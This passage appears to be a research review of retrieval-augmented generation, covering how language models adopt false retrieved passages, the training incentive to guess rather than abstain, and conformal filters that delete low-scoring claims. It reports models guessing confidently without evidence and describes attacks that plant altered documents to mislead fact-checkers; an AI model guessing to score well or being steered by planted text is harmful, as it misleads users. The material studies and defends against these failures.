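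Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, tested this on Llama-2-7B, using answers that people had labelled as truthful or hallucinated. For each attention head, they computed how close in meaning the output was to the retrieved words on which the head focused. For each feed-forward network, they computed how much it changed the model's prediction of the next word:

**Knowledge score = JSD(P before, P after)**

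P is the probability distribution over possible next words, and JSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how different two distributions are. Truthful answers had higher context scores than hallucinated ones on 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads. Hallucinated answers had higher knowledge scores in the later layers. The heads most closely associated with hallucination also tended to be copying heads, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.46.

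The researchers then added noise to the copying heads and amplified the late feed-forward networks, and did the same to other heads and networks as a control. Disturbing the suspected parts changed the likelihood of truthful answers significantly more than the control did, so these parts do influence the output. The researchers also report that strengthening the copying heads and weakening the late feed-forward networks made Llama models' answers more truthful.

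But every retrieved passage in that study was accurate, so the model hallucinated when it failed to use a good passage, not when it followed a false one. If the passage is false, a copying head that works perfectly will copy the false answer. Strengthening those heads would then presumably do harm, though the experiment did not test this.

The roles of individual attention heads may not be stable either. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) examined six open models with up to eight billion parameters. According to a summary by Fouilhé and colleagues, it found that heads that favour the context and heads that favour memory can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly, so altering one head does not reliably steer a model. In their own work, Fouilhé and colleagues found that the memorized and supplied answers separate clearly only in the second half of a network, which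 indicates where the outcome becomes visible but not what causes it.

In *Where Does Robustness Live?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much each neuron in the model's feed-forward networks contributed to an answer, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They found 7,380 candidate neurons for relevant documents and 7,036 for irrelevant ones, with 6,240 neurons on both lists. Most neurons that respond to retrieved text evidently do so whether or not the text is useful.

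The researchers selected small groups of neurons from these lists. They first trained the "irrelevant" neurons to stop the model from answering when the documents were useless. Then they trained all the selected neurons, along with three layers, to extract useful evidence from mixed documents. Average accuracy over seven question sets was 66.3%, compared with 60.1% for ordinary retrieval and 64.2% for the best rival training method when neither used a reranker.

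The researchers attribute the gain to the choice of neurons, but the overall score alone can't establish this because the method also trained whole layers on summaries written by a stronger model. Their irrelevant documents also had a relevance score of zero, so a neuron that helps a model ignore an unrelated page, such as a history of the airbag, may not help it ignore a convincing page about the wrong film.

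### The incentive to guess

None of this explains why a model answers when neither its memory nor the passage contains an answer. Hard distractors, by definition, cause models to do this. Joren and colleagues (2025) call retrieved text "sufficient context" if it contains enough information to answer the question. A model with insufficient context and no relevant memory should abstain.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training discourages this. Part of their argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They show that a model which can't tell valid statements from errors must also generate errors:

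**error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ**

The misclassification rate measures how often the model fails to tell valid statements from plausible errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ is a calibration term that should be small after pretraining. Each correct birthday has 364 wrong alternatives, so |V| / |E| is tiny and the bound is strong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text has no mistakes.

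Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. If tests deducted one point for a wrong answer, guessing would beat abstaining on average only when p was above one half.

This theory concerns errors in general and does not rest on experiments with retrieved passages. It would plausibly apply to them, though, because a distractor supplies a candidate answer to a model that has learned to guess.

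Lai and Huang also tested passages without the answer. On events after its training cutoff, GPT-4.1 mini could give 4.8% of the answers from memory but declined only 27.0% of the questions, so it answered roughly two-thirds of them with no sign of having the answer in memory and no passage that stated it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could give even fewer answers from memory (1.8%) but declined 80.9% of the questions. The incentive to guess may be common to the whole industry, but developers can evidently do a good deal to counter it.

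More abstention isn't always better. On questions about events before GPT-5.1's cutoff, the Verify prompt made the model decline so often that its accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%. It also adopted more planted answers from false passages. Another model, o4-mini, had to name the caucus that two members of Congress tried to form in 2021. Under Verify, it declined when the passage correctly named the America First Caucus, but answered "Freedom First Caucus" when the passage gave that false name.

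A false passage can look like sufficient context because it contains an answer. A model that abstained whenever the retrieved text lacked an answer would not be misled by related passages that are insufficient, but it could still repeat the answer from a false passage.

### Does machine-written text have an advantage?

Language models wrote many of the false passages in these experiments. If models favour machine-written text, the experiments exaggerate the danger from ordinary pages.

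In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) studied what happens when a model retrieves its own writing. They asked models open questions, such as who the best Twitch streamers are, and supplied pages from real search results. They then had the model expand one or more of its answers into online articles, added these to the sources, and asked again, for up to 30 rounds. In 1,216 of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all showed the effect, and a single article could trigger it.

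The study shows a preference for the model's own work rather than for machine-written text in general. When an article based on the model's own answer competed with the original pages, the model cited that article 38.9% of the time. It cited other machine-written pages 9.4% of the time and human-written pages 7.4%. After adjusting for eight quality ratings, the researchers found that being the model's own work added about 26 percentage points to an article's citation rate, while being machine-written added nothing.

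Those articles repeated the model's answer and also used its style, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Druck and Smith suggest a test that would help, in which the article written by the model supports a different answer from the model's own. A distractor usually supports a different answer too, so if self-preference depends on agreement, it should make distractors less persuasive.

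Tests with machine-written distractors are probably safe from this bias as long as one model writes the passages and others answer. Amiraz and colleagues used separate models for the two roles, and their generated passages were less distracting than reranked ones anyway. Lai and Huang also separated the roles, using Gemini to write passages for six models from other developers. A test in which a model reads its own false passages would be harder to interpret.

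In these simulations, collapse means less variety in answers to questions of opinion, and Druck and Smith left out questions with one correct answer. But the same process might entrench an error if someone published a model's false answer and the model later retrieved it. A detection program classified 42.7% of the pages ChatGPT cited for the study's questions in June 2026 as at least partly machine-written, though it couldn't identify which came from ChatGPT's own answers.

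### Where scale should help

If weak memory is the problem, larger models should do better, because they memorize more. Fouilhé and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between the size of their 31 models and how often they kept the memorized answer. The correlation is partly due to small models never having learned the facts, but it was still 0.48 for capital cities, which most of the models knew. The largest model had only 32 billion parameters. Further training after pretraining made some model families rely more on memory and others less.

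By contrast, according to *MillStone* (2025), the ConflictBank study of 533,000 claims found larger models more susceptible to knowledge conflicts than smaller ones in the same family. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) found larger models better at judging whether their input data was factual, but the task was to turn data into text, not to answer questions. A model that recognizes a falsehood may also still follow it.

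Even a very large model can't recall facts that weren't in its training data. Under the baseline prompt, GPT-5.1 adopted 42.7% of planted answers about events before its cutoff and 92.0% of those about later events.

The work on internal circuits does not clearly predict the effect of scale, since a model of any size needs to copy from its context. The incentive to guess depends on how developers train and grade their models, so scale alone should not remove it. There is less evidence on self-preference. Druck and Smith saw some smaller models collapse faster in early trials, but three of the leading models of early 2026 still collapsed in most simulations.

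## 2024: filtering claims with a statistical guarantee

Even the newest models in these studies sometimes repeated a false passage, so it makes sense to check an answer before a user sees it. A factuality filter does this by deleting claims that score below a cut-off, but the cut-off is hard to choose because a score of 0.7 from a language model has no fixed meaning. In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto found a way to set the cut-off with a statistical guarantee, using a small number of labelled answers. Their experiments used no retrieved passages, but later researchers applied the method to RAG.

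### From sets of labels to shorter answers

The method comes from conformal prediction, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes as a way to put rigorous bounds on a model's errors with no assumptions about the model and very few about the data. It usually replaces a single prediction with a set. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the example of an image classifier labeling photos of fox squirrels. The classifier returns one label for an easy photo and several for a hard one, so that its sets include the right label 90% of the time on average.

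Sets work badly for text because nobody can list every possible paragraph, and a user who asks for one biography doesn't want several. Mohri and Hashimoto avoided this problem by noticing that a vague answer already represents a set of more specific ones. For example, if the full answer to where Abraham Lincoln was born is Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, the answer "Kentucky" covers that farm and every other place in the state. It is correct because the true birthplace is one of those places. Deleting details from an answer therefore has the same effect as adding labels to a set, and an answer with no details left can't be wrong because it covers every possibility.

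### Setting the threshold

The developer first collects a calibration set, a sample of questions like those the system will receive. The system answers each question and scores the claims as usual, and people then label each claim true or false.

For each calibration answer, the developer finds the lowest threshold that would have removed all of its false claims. This is the answer's critical score:

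**r = inf { t : at every threshold from t upwards, all the remaining claims are true }**

*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes the formula's critical score more directly, as the highest score of any false claim in the answer. Here is an invented answer about a lighthouse.

| Claim | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| It stands on the north coast | 0.95 | True |
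| It dates from 1871 | 0.70 | False |
| It has red and white stripes | 0.60 | True |
| Its first keeper was a sailor | 0.30 | False |

The critical score is 0.70. Deleting every claim that scores 0.70 or lower removes both errors, while any lower threshold would leave the wrong date. This threshold also removes the true claim about the stripes, because that claim scored lower than the wrong date. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible critical score, which is 0 here.

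(In Mohri and Hashimoto's version, a claim that scores exactly at the threshold stays, and tiny random numbers break any ties. Chen and colleagues keep only claims above the threshold, which is simpler, so the examples here follow them.)

The developer then sorts the n critical scores from lowest to highest and uses the k-th as the threshold for all future answers:

**k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉**

The brackets mean rounding up, and 1 − α is the target factuality. With nine calibration answers and α = 0.2, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8. Suppose the nine critical scores are these:

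| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical score | 0 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

The eighth is 0.70, which belongs to the lighthouse. A new answer then arrives with four claims that score 0.96, 0.81, 0.66 and 0.52. The filter keeps the first two and deletes the others, whether or not they are true. If the claim at 0.81 is false, the filter has failed on this answer.

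Raising the target to 90% would move the threshold to the ninth score, 0.93, and the new answer would keep only one claim.

### Why it works

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration answers and the new answer could swap places without changing their joint distribution. This assumption holds if all ten questions are drawn at random from the same pool and share the same model, scorer and labelling rules.

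The new answer also has a critical score, although nobody has labelled its claims. Under exchangeability, that score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. The filter removes every false claim if the score is no higher than the threshold, which happens when it ranks among the lowest eight. The probability of this is 8/10, exactly the target.

The same reasoning works for any number of calibration answers. If r₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest calibration score and there are no ties,

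**P(no false claim survives) = P(r_new ≤ r₍ₖ₎) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α**

Ties can only raise this probability. Without ties, rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1) to it, so the filter is only slightly stricter than necessary.

The "+ 1" counts the new answer, and leaving it out would break the guarantee. With ten calibration answers and an 80% target, the formula sets the threshold at the ninth-lowest score. A new answer has an 82% chance of ranking among the lowest nine of eleven. Without the "+ 1", the threshold would be the eighth-lowest score, and the chance would fall to 73%.

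This argument holds even if the scores are random, but some false claims would then get very high scores by luck, and the threshold would have to rise until few claims were left. The scorer does have to be fixed in advance. If developers tune it on the calibration answers, it will probably do better on those than on new ones, and the two sets will no longer be exchangeable.

### How many labelled answers it takes

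With 50 calibration answers and a 95% target, k is 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, which rounds up to 49, so the threshold is the second-highest critical score. With a 99% target, k is 50.49, which rounds up to 51, but there are only 50 scores. The only threshold that satisfies the formula is then infinite, and the filter meets the guarantee by deleting every claim in every answer.

With n labelled answers, the highest target that has a finite threshold is n/(n + 1), or about 98% for 50 answers. A 99% target needs at least 99 labelled answers, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the worst critical score in the set.

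A small calibration set also makes the result less dependable. The guarantee averages over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, but a developer usually draws one and keeps it. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of the true success rate for a single fixed set:

**success rate ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋**

For a 90% target and 1,000 calibration examples, the filter's success rate usually falls between 88% and 92%, and they recommend about 1,000 examples for most purposes. With 50 examples, the same formula gives a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so an unlucky developer could unknowingly end up with a filter that succeeds only a little over 80% of the time.

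### What the guarantee leaves out

An 80% target means that, on average, four in five filtered answers contain no false claims. It doesn't limit how many errors the fifth can contain, nor does it mean that each remaining claim has an 80% chance of being true. One wrong date in a long biography counts as a failure, so longer answers are less likely to pass through the filter intact.

The guarantee is also an average over questions. Such a marginal guarantee can hide large differences. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population split into two groups, one with 90% of the people and the other with 10%. A method that is always right for the first group and always wrong for the second has 90% coverage overall. A conditional guarantee would have to hold for each group separately or, in its strongest form, for each individual question.

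The guarantee counts a claim as true if the labellers marked it true. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves, checking them with Google, because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels by crowdworkers. They counted factual and subjective claims as true, and unverifiable and false claims as false. If a labeller missed convincing errors, the threshold would be too low, and the calculation would not reveal the mistake. The guarantee also assumes that joining the surviving claims into prose neither adds nor loses a claim. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing users the list of claims alongside the prose so that they can check.

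An empty answer counts as a success under the guarantee. Suppose a filter meets an 80% target exactly but empties half of the answers. All its failures are in the other half, so 40% of the non-empty answers contain a false claim. The guarantee still holds, but I doubt many users would expect that from an "80%" guarantee.

### The first results

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three sets: biography requests, Natural Questions, and MATH (competition problems). They split each set in half at random 1,000 times, computed the threshold on one half and measured the empirical factuality on the other. Factuality followed the target closely on average, but varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, which is unsurprising with 25 answers in each half.

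The table gives approximate results for their best practical scorer, the one based on repeated answers.

| Questions | Answers with no false claim, unfiltered | Filtered | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25–30% | 80% | Half |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | A quarter |
| MATH | 75% | 90% | A tenth |

Most of GPT-4's original biographies contained at least one false claim, so raising the share with none to 80% is a large improvement. At that target, most biographies lost around half their claims, so the filter wasn't just removing the hard cases and leaving the easy ones intact. Filtering could leave few details. The tested biography of Zamfir Ralli-Arbore, for example, kept little more than the years of his birth and death and a description of him as a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia.

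They also tried a weaker guarantee, that at least a given fraction of the retained claims would be true (70% for biographies), but it let them keep few additional claims.

In one mathematics problem, GPT-4 had to add i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. It got the middle term wrong, and therefore the total. The filter deleted the incorrect step and the total, leaving a correct partial solution for the user to finish. But the method judges each claim on its own, and a step in a proof may make no sense without the one before it. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) makes this objection and points to a later variant, "coherent factuality", which requires the remaining steps to support one another. This variant needs a map of which steps depend on which, and in practice there may not be a reliable one. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026)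 avoids deletion by steering the model towards high-scoring answers, and reports more useful output than filtering, especially where claims depend heavily on one another.

### Guarantees for kinds of question

The original filter's guarantee holds only on average, and the filter deletes too much. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) try to fix both weaknesses.

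Without strong assumptions about the data, a guarantee for every individual question would require output so cautious that it is worthless. A guarantee for each of several groups is possible, and the simplest method is to compute a separate threshold from each group's calibration answers. This needs a lot of labelled data. A group with ten calibration answers can't have a target above 10/11, or about 91%, unless the filter removes every claim.

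Cherian and colleagues instead let the threshold vary with features of the question and answer, using a procedure they had published the year before. In its simplest form, the threshold is a sum:

**τ(x) = β₀ + β₁ · [x is in group 1] + β₂ · [x is in group 2] + …**

Each bracket is 1 if the question belongs to the group and 0 if it doesn't. The groups can overlap, so a question can be both about medicine and about a rare subject. Quantile regression chooses the coefficients to minimize a total penalty. For each calibration answer, the penalty is 1 − α for each unit the threshold is below the answer's critical score, or α for each unit it is above. With α = 0.1, the penalty per unit is nine times larger below the critical score than above it, so about 90% of critical scores end up at or below the fitted threshold. If β₀ is the only coefficient, the result is essentially the original filter.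 The procedure also includes the new question in the regression, with trial values for its unknown critical score, which serves the same purpose as the "+ 1" in the simpler formula.

With a little randomization at the boundary, this gives

**P(no false claim survives | question in group G) = 1 − α**

for every group on the list. Someone still has to write the list, and the guarantee doesn't extend to groups that nobody thought of.

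The test used biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, grouped by how many views each page received in January 2023. Labelling that many by hand would have been very expensive, so a language model checked the claims against passages from Wikipedia. With a single threshold for everyone, the error rate varied with the subject's popularity and was higher for obscure people than the overall rate. The new method held the error rate close to the target in every group by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

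In this experiment, a biography passed if it had no more than three false claims, a much looser criterion than the original one. The available scores didn't separate true claims from false ones well enough to support a stricter guarantee. When the researchers tried to allow no false claims while keeping most of the text, they could rarely guarantee success with a probability above 50%.

### Keeping more of the answer

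The second weakness is easiest to see in Cherian and colleagues' medical experiment, in which GPT-3.5-Turbo answered several thousand health questions and the filter had a 90% target. Using the score based on repeated answers, the filter kept an average of 24% of the claims. Cherian and colleagues then used a technique they call conditional boosting, which trains a weighted combination of four scores to keep as many claims as possible while still meeting the target. This raised the average to 39%, but the filter still deleted most of the claims.

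Their other technique lowers the target probability when a high one would remove most of the answer. For each question, it predicts the highest probability of leaving no false claims that would still keep about 70% of the claims, and reports that probability to the user. When asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote a short paragraph about ages, doses and intervals. The original filter, set at 90%, deleted nearly all of it, while the adaptive one kept nearly all of it, with a stated probability of 63% that it contained no false claim.

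Across the medical questions, these probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and were well calibrated. Of the answers with a stated probability between 70% and 75%, for instance, roughly that share were free of false claims. Reporting a variable probability is more honest than promising a fixed one and removing the whole answer to meet it, but keeping more text increases the risk of error. A patient reading the shingles answer has more than a one in three chance of reading something false. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, object that high-stakes uses need a fixed error rate.

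The medical labels also warrant some caution. GPT-3.5-Turbo both wrote the answers and judged whether a reference answer supported each claim, and language models had written many of the reference answers. A true claim could count as false if the reference left it out. The percentages therefore measure agreement with the references, which is related to medical accuracy but not the same.

Noh and colleagues also trace some of the lost claims to the critical score itself. It depends on only one false claim per answer, so a single bad rating can raise the threshold considerably. In the worked example, if the scorer had given the lighthouse's wrong date 0.90 instead of 0.70, the threshold for every future answer would have risen to 0.90. Their alternative multiplies the scores of an answer's claims together, starting with the highest, and stops before the product falls below a calibrated threshold.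 Claims scoring 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 give products of 0.95, 0.86 and 0.68, so a threshold of 0.80 would keep the first two. They combine this with scores from several language models and a separate threshold for each group, and report keeping substantially more claims than either 2024 method while meeting the target.

All of these versions still need new questions to resemble the calibration set, although group guarantees allow the proportions of the groups to change. If obscure people make up 2% of the calibration questions but 30% of later ones, a single threshold may miss its overall target, while a filter that meets its target within each group will meet it for any mixture of them. But the answers within each group must still resemble those in the calibration set. If false claims become more plausible and the scorer rates them higher, critical scores rise within each group, and sorting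 questions by topic or popularity doesn't correct for that. Cherian and colleagues left such changes to further research, and experiments in 2026 tested one of them by inserting plausible false claims.

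## 2025: checking claims against retrieved text

The filters of 2024 mostly scored a claim by a language model's confidence in it. In a RAG system, a scorer can instead compare each claim with the retrieved passages, which should help most on subjects where the model's own knowledge is limited. The score then mostly estimates whether the text supports the claim, rather than whether the claim is true, as a confidence score does. A false claim can therefore score well if the retrieved text contains the same error.

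### Ways to score a claim

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. It can compare a claim with the whole reference at once or with one sentence at a time. Comparing by sentence requires a rule for combining the results, and Chen and colleagues define two. "Conservative" entailment rejects a claim if any sentence contradicts it, and otherwise counts it as supported if at least one sentence supports it. "Average" entailment ignores the neutral sentences and averages the scores of the rest.

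Sentences can lose their meaning out of context. "He wrote it for the film" supports no claim unless the scorer also has the text that identifies "he" and "it". *Fast and Faithful* (2026) recommends giving a checker all the retrieved text, since cutting it can silently remove the evidence that settles a claim.

A method that takes less compute reuses the embeddings from dense retrieval to calculate the cosine similarity between a claim and a passage. The similarity is close to 1 when their embeddings are similar and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Prompting a language model to score the claim, given the question and the reference, takes the most compute. The model can combine evidence from several sentences, but its score may also reflect what it learned in training instead of the reference.

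*On the Scoring Functions for RAG-based Conformal Factuality*, from a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared three scorers: a language model without the reference, a language model with it, and an entailment model. The language model with the reference generally kept the most true claims and was more robust when the researchers added made-up claims to the answers. However, the entailment model let through the smallest share of false claims in that test. The better choice depends on whether it is worse to lose a true claim or keep a false one.

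### Conformal-RAG

Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*, built a filter called Conformal-RAG around embeddings. For each retrieved document d, it multiplies two similarities and keeps the highest product:

**R(claim) = max over d of [ sim(question, d) × sim(claim, d) ]**

If every product is negative, the score is 0. Suppose one document has a similarity of 0.8 to the question and 0.7 to the claim, and another has 0.5 and 0.9. The products are 0.56 and 0.45, so the claim scores 0.56. Because the two similarities are multiplied, a claim gains little from resembling a document that is off the topic of the question.

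The filter then sets its threshold as Mohri and Hashimoto's does. GPT-4o labels the calibration claims from the question, the correct answer and the retrieved documents, so nobody has to label them by hand. To give guarantees by group, Feng and colleagues went back to setting a separate threshold for each group. They considered the regression method of Cherian and colleagues close to impractical because it has to run again for every new question.

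Tests of Conformal-RAG used three sets of general-knowledge questions and one set of medical questions, with GPT-4o writing the answers. The baseline was a filter that used a language model's confidence without retrieved text. On biographies, both filters met an 85% target, but Conformal-RAG removed 8.9% of the claims while the baseline removed 86.8%.

This large difference doesn't show that the score is good at finding errors. Feng and colleagues point out that factuality often levelled off above the lower targets because answers based on retrieved documents contained few false claims before filtering. If well over 85% of answers have no errors, a filter can meet an 85% target without deleting anything, even if its scorer is poor. The biography test was probably close to this situation, since the filter removed only 8.9% of claims.

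A true claim can also score low, as in a medical example that asked how soon someone can take Tylenol after a cocktail. The filter gave 0.231 to the claim that no exact waiting time is specified, and deleted it because the threshold for a 75% target was 0.257. It kept a claim about advice from Britain's National Health Service, which scored 0.472. Feng and colleagues count this as a success because they consider the deleted claim true but irrelevant. I'm not so sure, because someone who asks "how soon" would probably like to know that there is no set time.

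Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the same scorer on a harder task. Their system searched up to three times per question and used earlier results to write each new query. Without filtering, 56% to 76% of answers were fully supported, depending on the model and question set. With a 95% target, the share rose to between 96% and 97%, but the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims.

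The small calibration sets explain part of this loss. With 30 calibration answers, a 95% target puts the threshold at the highest critical score in the set, which raises the effective target to 30/31, or about 97%. But the results for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions suggest a problem with the score as well.

| Target factuality | Non-empty rate | Share of non-empty answers that are fully supported |
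|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64.6% | 70.3% |
| 85% | 46.4% | 74.3% |
| 90% | 32.0% | 73.9% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 71.7% |

Raising the target from 80% to 95% removed every claim from most of the remaining answers and left the others about as unreliable as before, so the filter met its target almost entirely by returning nothing. In this case, a high similarity score was evidently a poor indicator that the documents supported a claim. The score worked better with Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, where the share of non-empty answers that were fully supported rose from 78.2% to 93.8%. The exact figures are uncertain because each set had only 60 questions and the model that wrote the answers also labelled the claims.

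### False answers that resemble the source

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested similarity and entailment scores more directly. His detector classifies whole answers instead of separate claims, and its guarantee works in the opposite direction from a filter's. He calibrated it on hallucinated answers to catch about 95% of them, but the guarantee doesn't limit how often the detector flags faithful answers.

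The detector averaged three scores: the embedding distance between the answer and the closest document, the lowest entailment score among the answer's sentences, and the share of the answer's words with no close match in the documents.

| Test set | Source of the false answers | Hallucinations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
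| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | GPT-4, Llama 2, Mistral and others | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

With swapped answers, the detector seemed almost perfect. On HaluEval it flagged every faithful answer, so its guarantee held but was useless.

The average scores explain the difference. A higher score means that an answer looks more like a hallucination. On Natural Questions, the swapped answers came from other questions and had little to do with the document. They averaged 0.49 and the faithful answers 0.11, and the two groups' scores did not overlap, so a threshold of 0.47 separated them. On HaluEval, the false answers averaged 0.33 and the faithful ones 0.30. Catching 95% of the false answers required lowering the threshold to 0.06, which also flagged every faithful answer. Catching 80% still meant flagging 90% of the faithful answers.

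Sinha read 30 examples each from WikiBio and HaluEval. In WikiBio, 73% of GPT-3's hallucinations were invented facts, such as awards that the source never mentioned. In HaluEval, 87% of ChatGPT's were slight rewordings or inferences that seemed to follow from the source but introduced an error. He concludes that detecting hallucinations by similarity gets harder as models improve. This is plausible, but the two sets also contain different tasks.

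Two of the false-alarm rates call for some caution. Only about 8% of WikiBio's 238 texts were accurate, so the 50% rate is based on about 19 texts. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that RAGTruth's annotators missed many hallucinations. If so, some of the alarms counted as false on that dataset were correct.

The evidence against embeddings is also stronger than the evidence against entailment. On HaluEval, OpenAI's largest embedding model did no better than a small one and wrongly flagged 100% of faithful answers. A combination of two entailment models wrongly flagged 57% and still caught 93% of hallucinations. That false alarm rate is too high for most uses, but the result shows that entailment models detect something that embeddings miss.

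When asked whether each answer in HaluEval was faithful to the document, GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged only 7% of the faithful answers but missed a third of the hallucinations. Sinha takes the low false-alarm rate as proof that reasoning can solve the task. He estimates that embeddings would wrongly flag about 78% of faithful answers if they caught the same share of hallucinations. The language model was therefore far better, but not good enough to rely on alone.

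### A false passage in the reference

All of these tests judged answers against the documents. Some designs make this standard explicit. *Retromorphic Testing* is meant for settings where the retrieved documents are the authoritative record. *CiteGuard*, presented at ICML in 2026, limits the share of unsupported claims among those it keeps. With the limit set at 10%, that share fell from around 30% to below 10%, and the system still kept 86% to 92% of supported claims. Neither design is built to detect false claims that the documents support.

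In the original version of the song example, an entailment scorer would probably have rejected the claim about *Smokey and the Bandit II*, because one passage denies it and the other names a different film. The passage with the denial misled the answering model, but it is correct, so a checker could still use it.

This example replaces that passage with the imaginary page stating that Nelson wrote the song for *Smokey*. It assumes that each page has one relevant sentence, and that the scorer gives 1 for support and 0 for contradiction and treats the two films as incompatible answers. The table shows how the two sentence-level rules would score each claim.

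| Pages in the reference | Claim about the song's film | Rejects on any contradiction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and one false page | *Honeysuckle Rose* (true) | Rejected | 0.50 |
| Gold and one false page | *Smokey* (false) | Rejected | 0.50 |
| Gold and two false pages | *Honeysuckle Rose* (true) | Rejected | 0.33 |
| Gold and two false pages | *Smokey* (false) | Rejected | 0.67 |
| One false page only | *Honeysuckle Rose* (true) | Rejected | 0 |
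| One false page only | *Smokey* (false) | Accepted | 1 |

The conservative rule stops the false claim as long as the gold passage is present, but a single false page makes it delete the true claim too, leaving the user with an empty answer. Averaging can't separate the two claims when the pages are evenly split, and it favours the false one once a second page repeats the error. With a threshold of 0.6, the filter would then keep *Smokey* and delete *Honeysuckle Rose*. When the false page is the only one retrieved, both rules accept the false claim.

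The result also depends on the assumption that the answers are incompatible. A song can appear in two films, so a scorer might reasonably find no contradiction between the pages, in which case both claims would pass under either rule.

Conformal-RAG keeps only the highest product as a claim's score, so the gold passage can never lower the score of a false claim. A false page that closely matches both the question and the claim gives the claim a high score, whatever the other documents contain.

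### Fact-checkers with bad evidence

Several studies have given fact-checking systems misleading evidence. In *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025), Zeng, Gupta and colleagues collected 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, with verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and searched Reddit for posts about the claims. These posts mislead by framing or omission, or by discussing a different year from the one in the claim, and rarely contain an outright falsehood.

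All eight models judged the claims more accurately without any posts. Adding the five posts that best matched each claim lowered their accuracy by between 0.5 and 12 percentage points. When the researchers supplied only misleading posts, every model scored below 50%, even though the only choices were true and false. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 74.5% to 36.0%. This condition is harsh by design, since the researchers classed a post as misleading if it had caused GPT-4 to give the wrong verdict. The losses from ordinary retrieval are a better guide to normal use, although a system that searches only Reddit is not typical.

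In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) used ordinary Google results instead. They found 611 claims that, according to GPT-4, some of the top ten pages supported and others refuted. For example, Iran's Mehr News Agency reported that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron, but the BBC contradicted this.

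One of their methods, which resembles average entailment, has the model answer separately from each paragraph and takes the majority answer. Its accuracy was about 80%, compared with 71% to 78% when the model was given all the paragraphs at once. But 486 of the 611 claims were false, so always answering "no" would score 79.5%, exactly what Mistral scored with majority voting. On macro-F1, which gives true and false claims equal weight, all three models scored about 46 with voting, whereas Llama-3.1 scored 66 and Mistral 71 when they answered from all the paragraphs together.

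Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, gave each method three documents for each of 638 claims and replaced none, one, two or all three with false evidence. On average, the most damaging attack changed key facts in genuine documents, such as names, dates and amounts, but kept the style intact. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts from GPT-5.4 under this attack.

| Method | No false documents | One | Two | Three |
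|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: a single judgement | 50.2 | 38.7 | 33.2 | 18.2 |
| SAFE: checks each fact separately | 49.2 | 16.8 | 11.0 | 4.4 |
| RAFTS: argues both sides before judging | 51.7 | 9.2 | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| STEEL: assesses the evidence in stages | 53.9 | 32.9 | 17.1 | 6.3 |

SAFE is the closest of the four to a factuality filter, because it splits text into separate facts and checks each one. When one of the three documents was false, its accuracy fell by about two-thirds, a much larger drop than for a single direct judgement. Splitting an answer into claims doesn't help if the checker compares each claim with a bad source.

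The scoring exaggerates the losses because it counted only exact matches among six possible verdicts, which ranged from true to false plus "uncertain". A checker given two documents supporting a claim and one contradicting it might sensibly return "mostly true" and get no credit. When Wang and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, one false document still caused large drops, from 82.4 to 53.7 for SAFE and from 82.5 to 61.4 for RAFTS.

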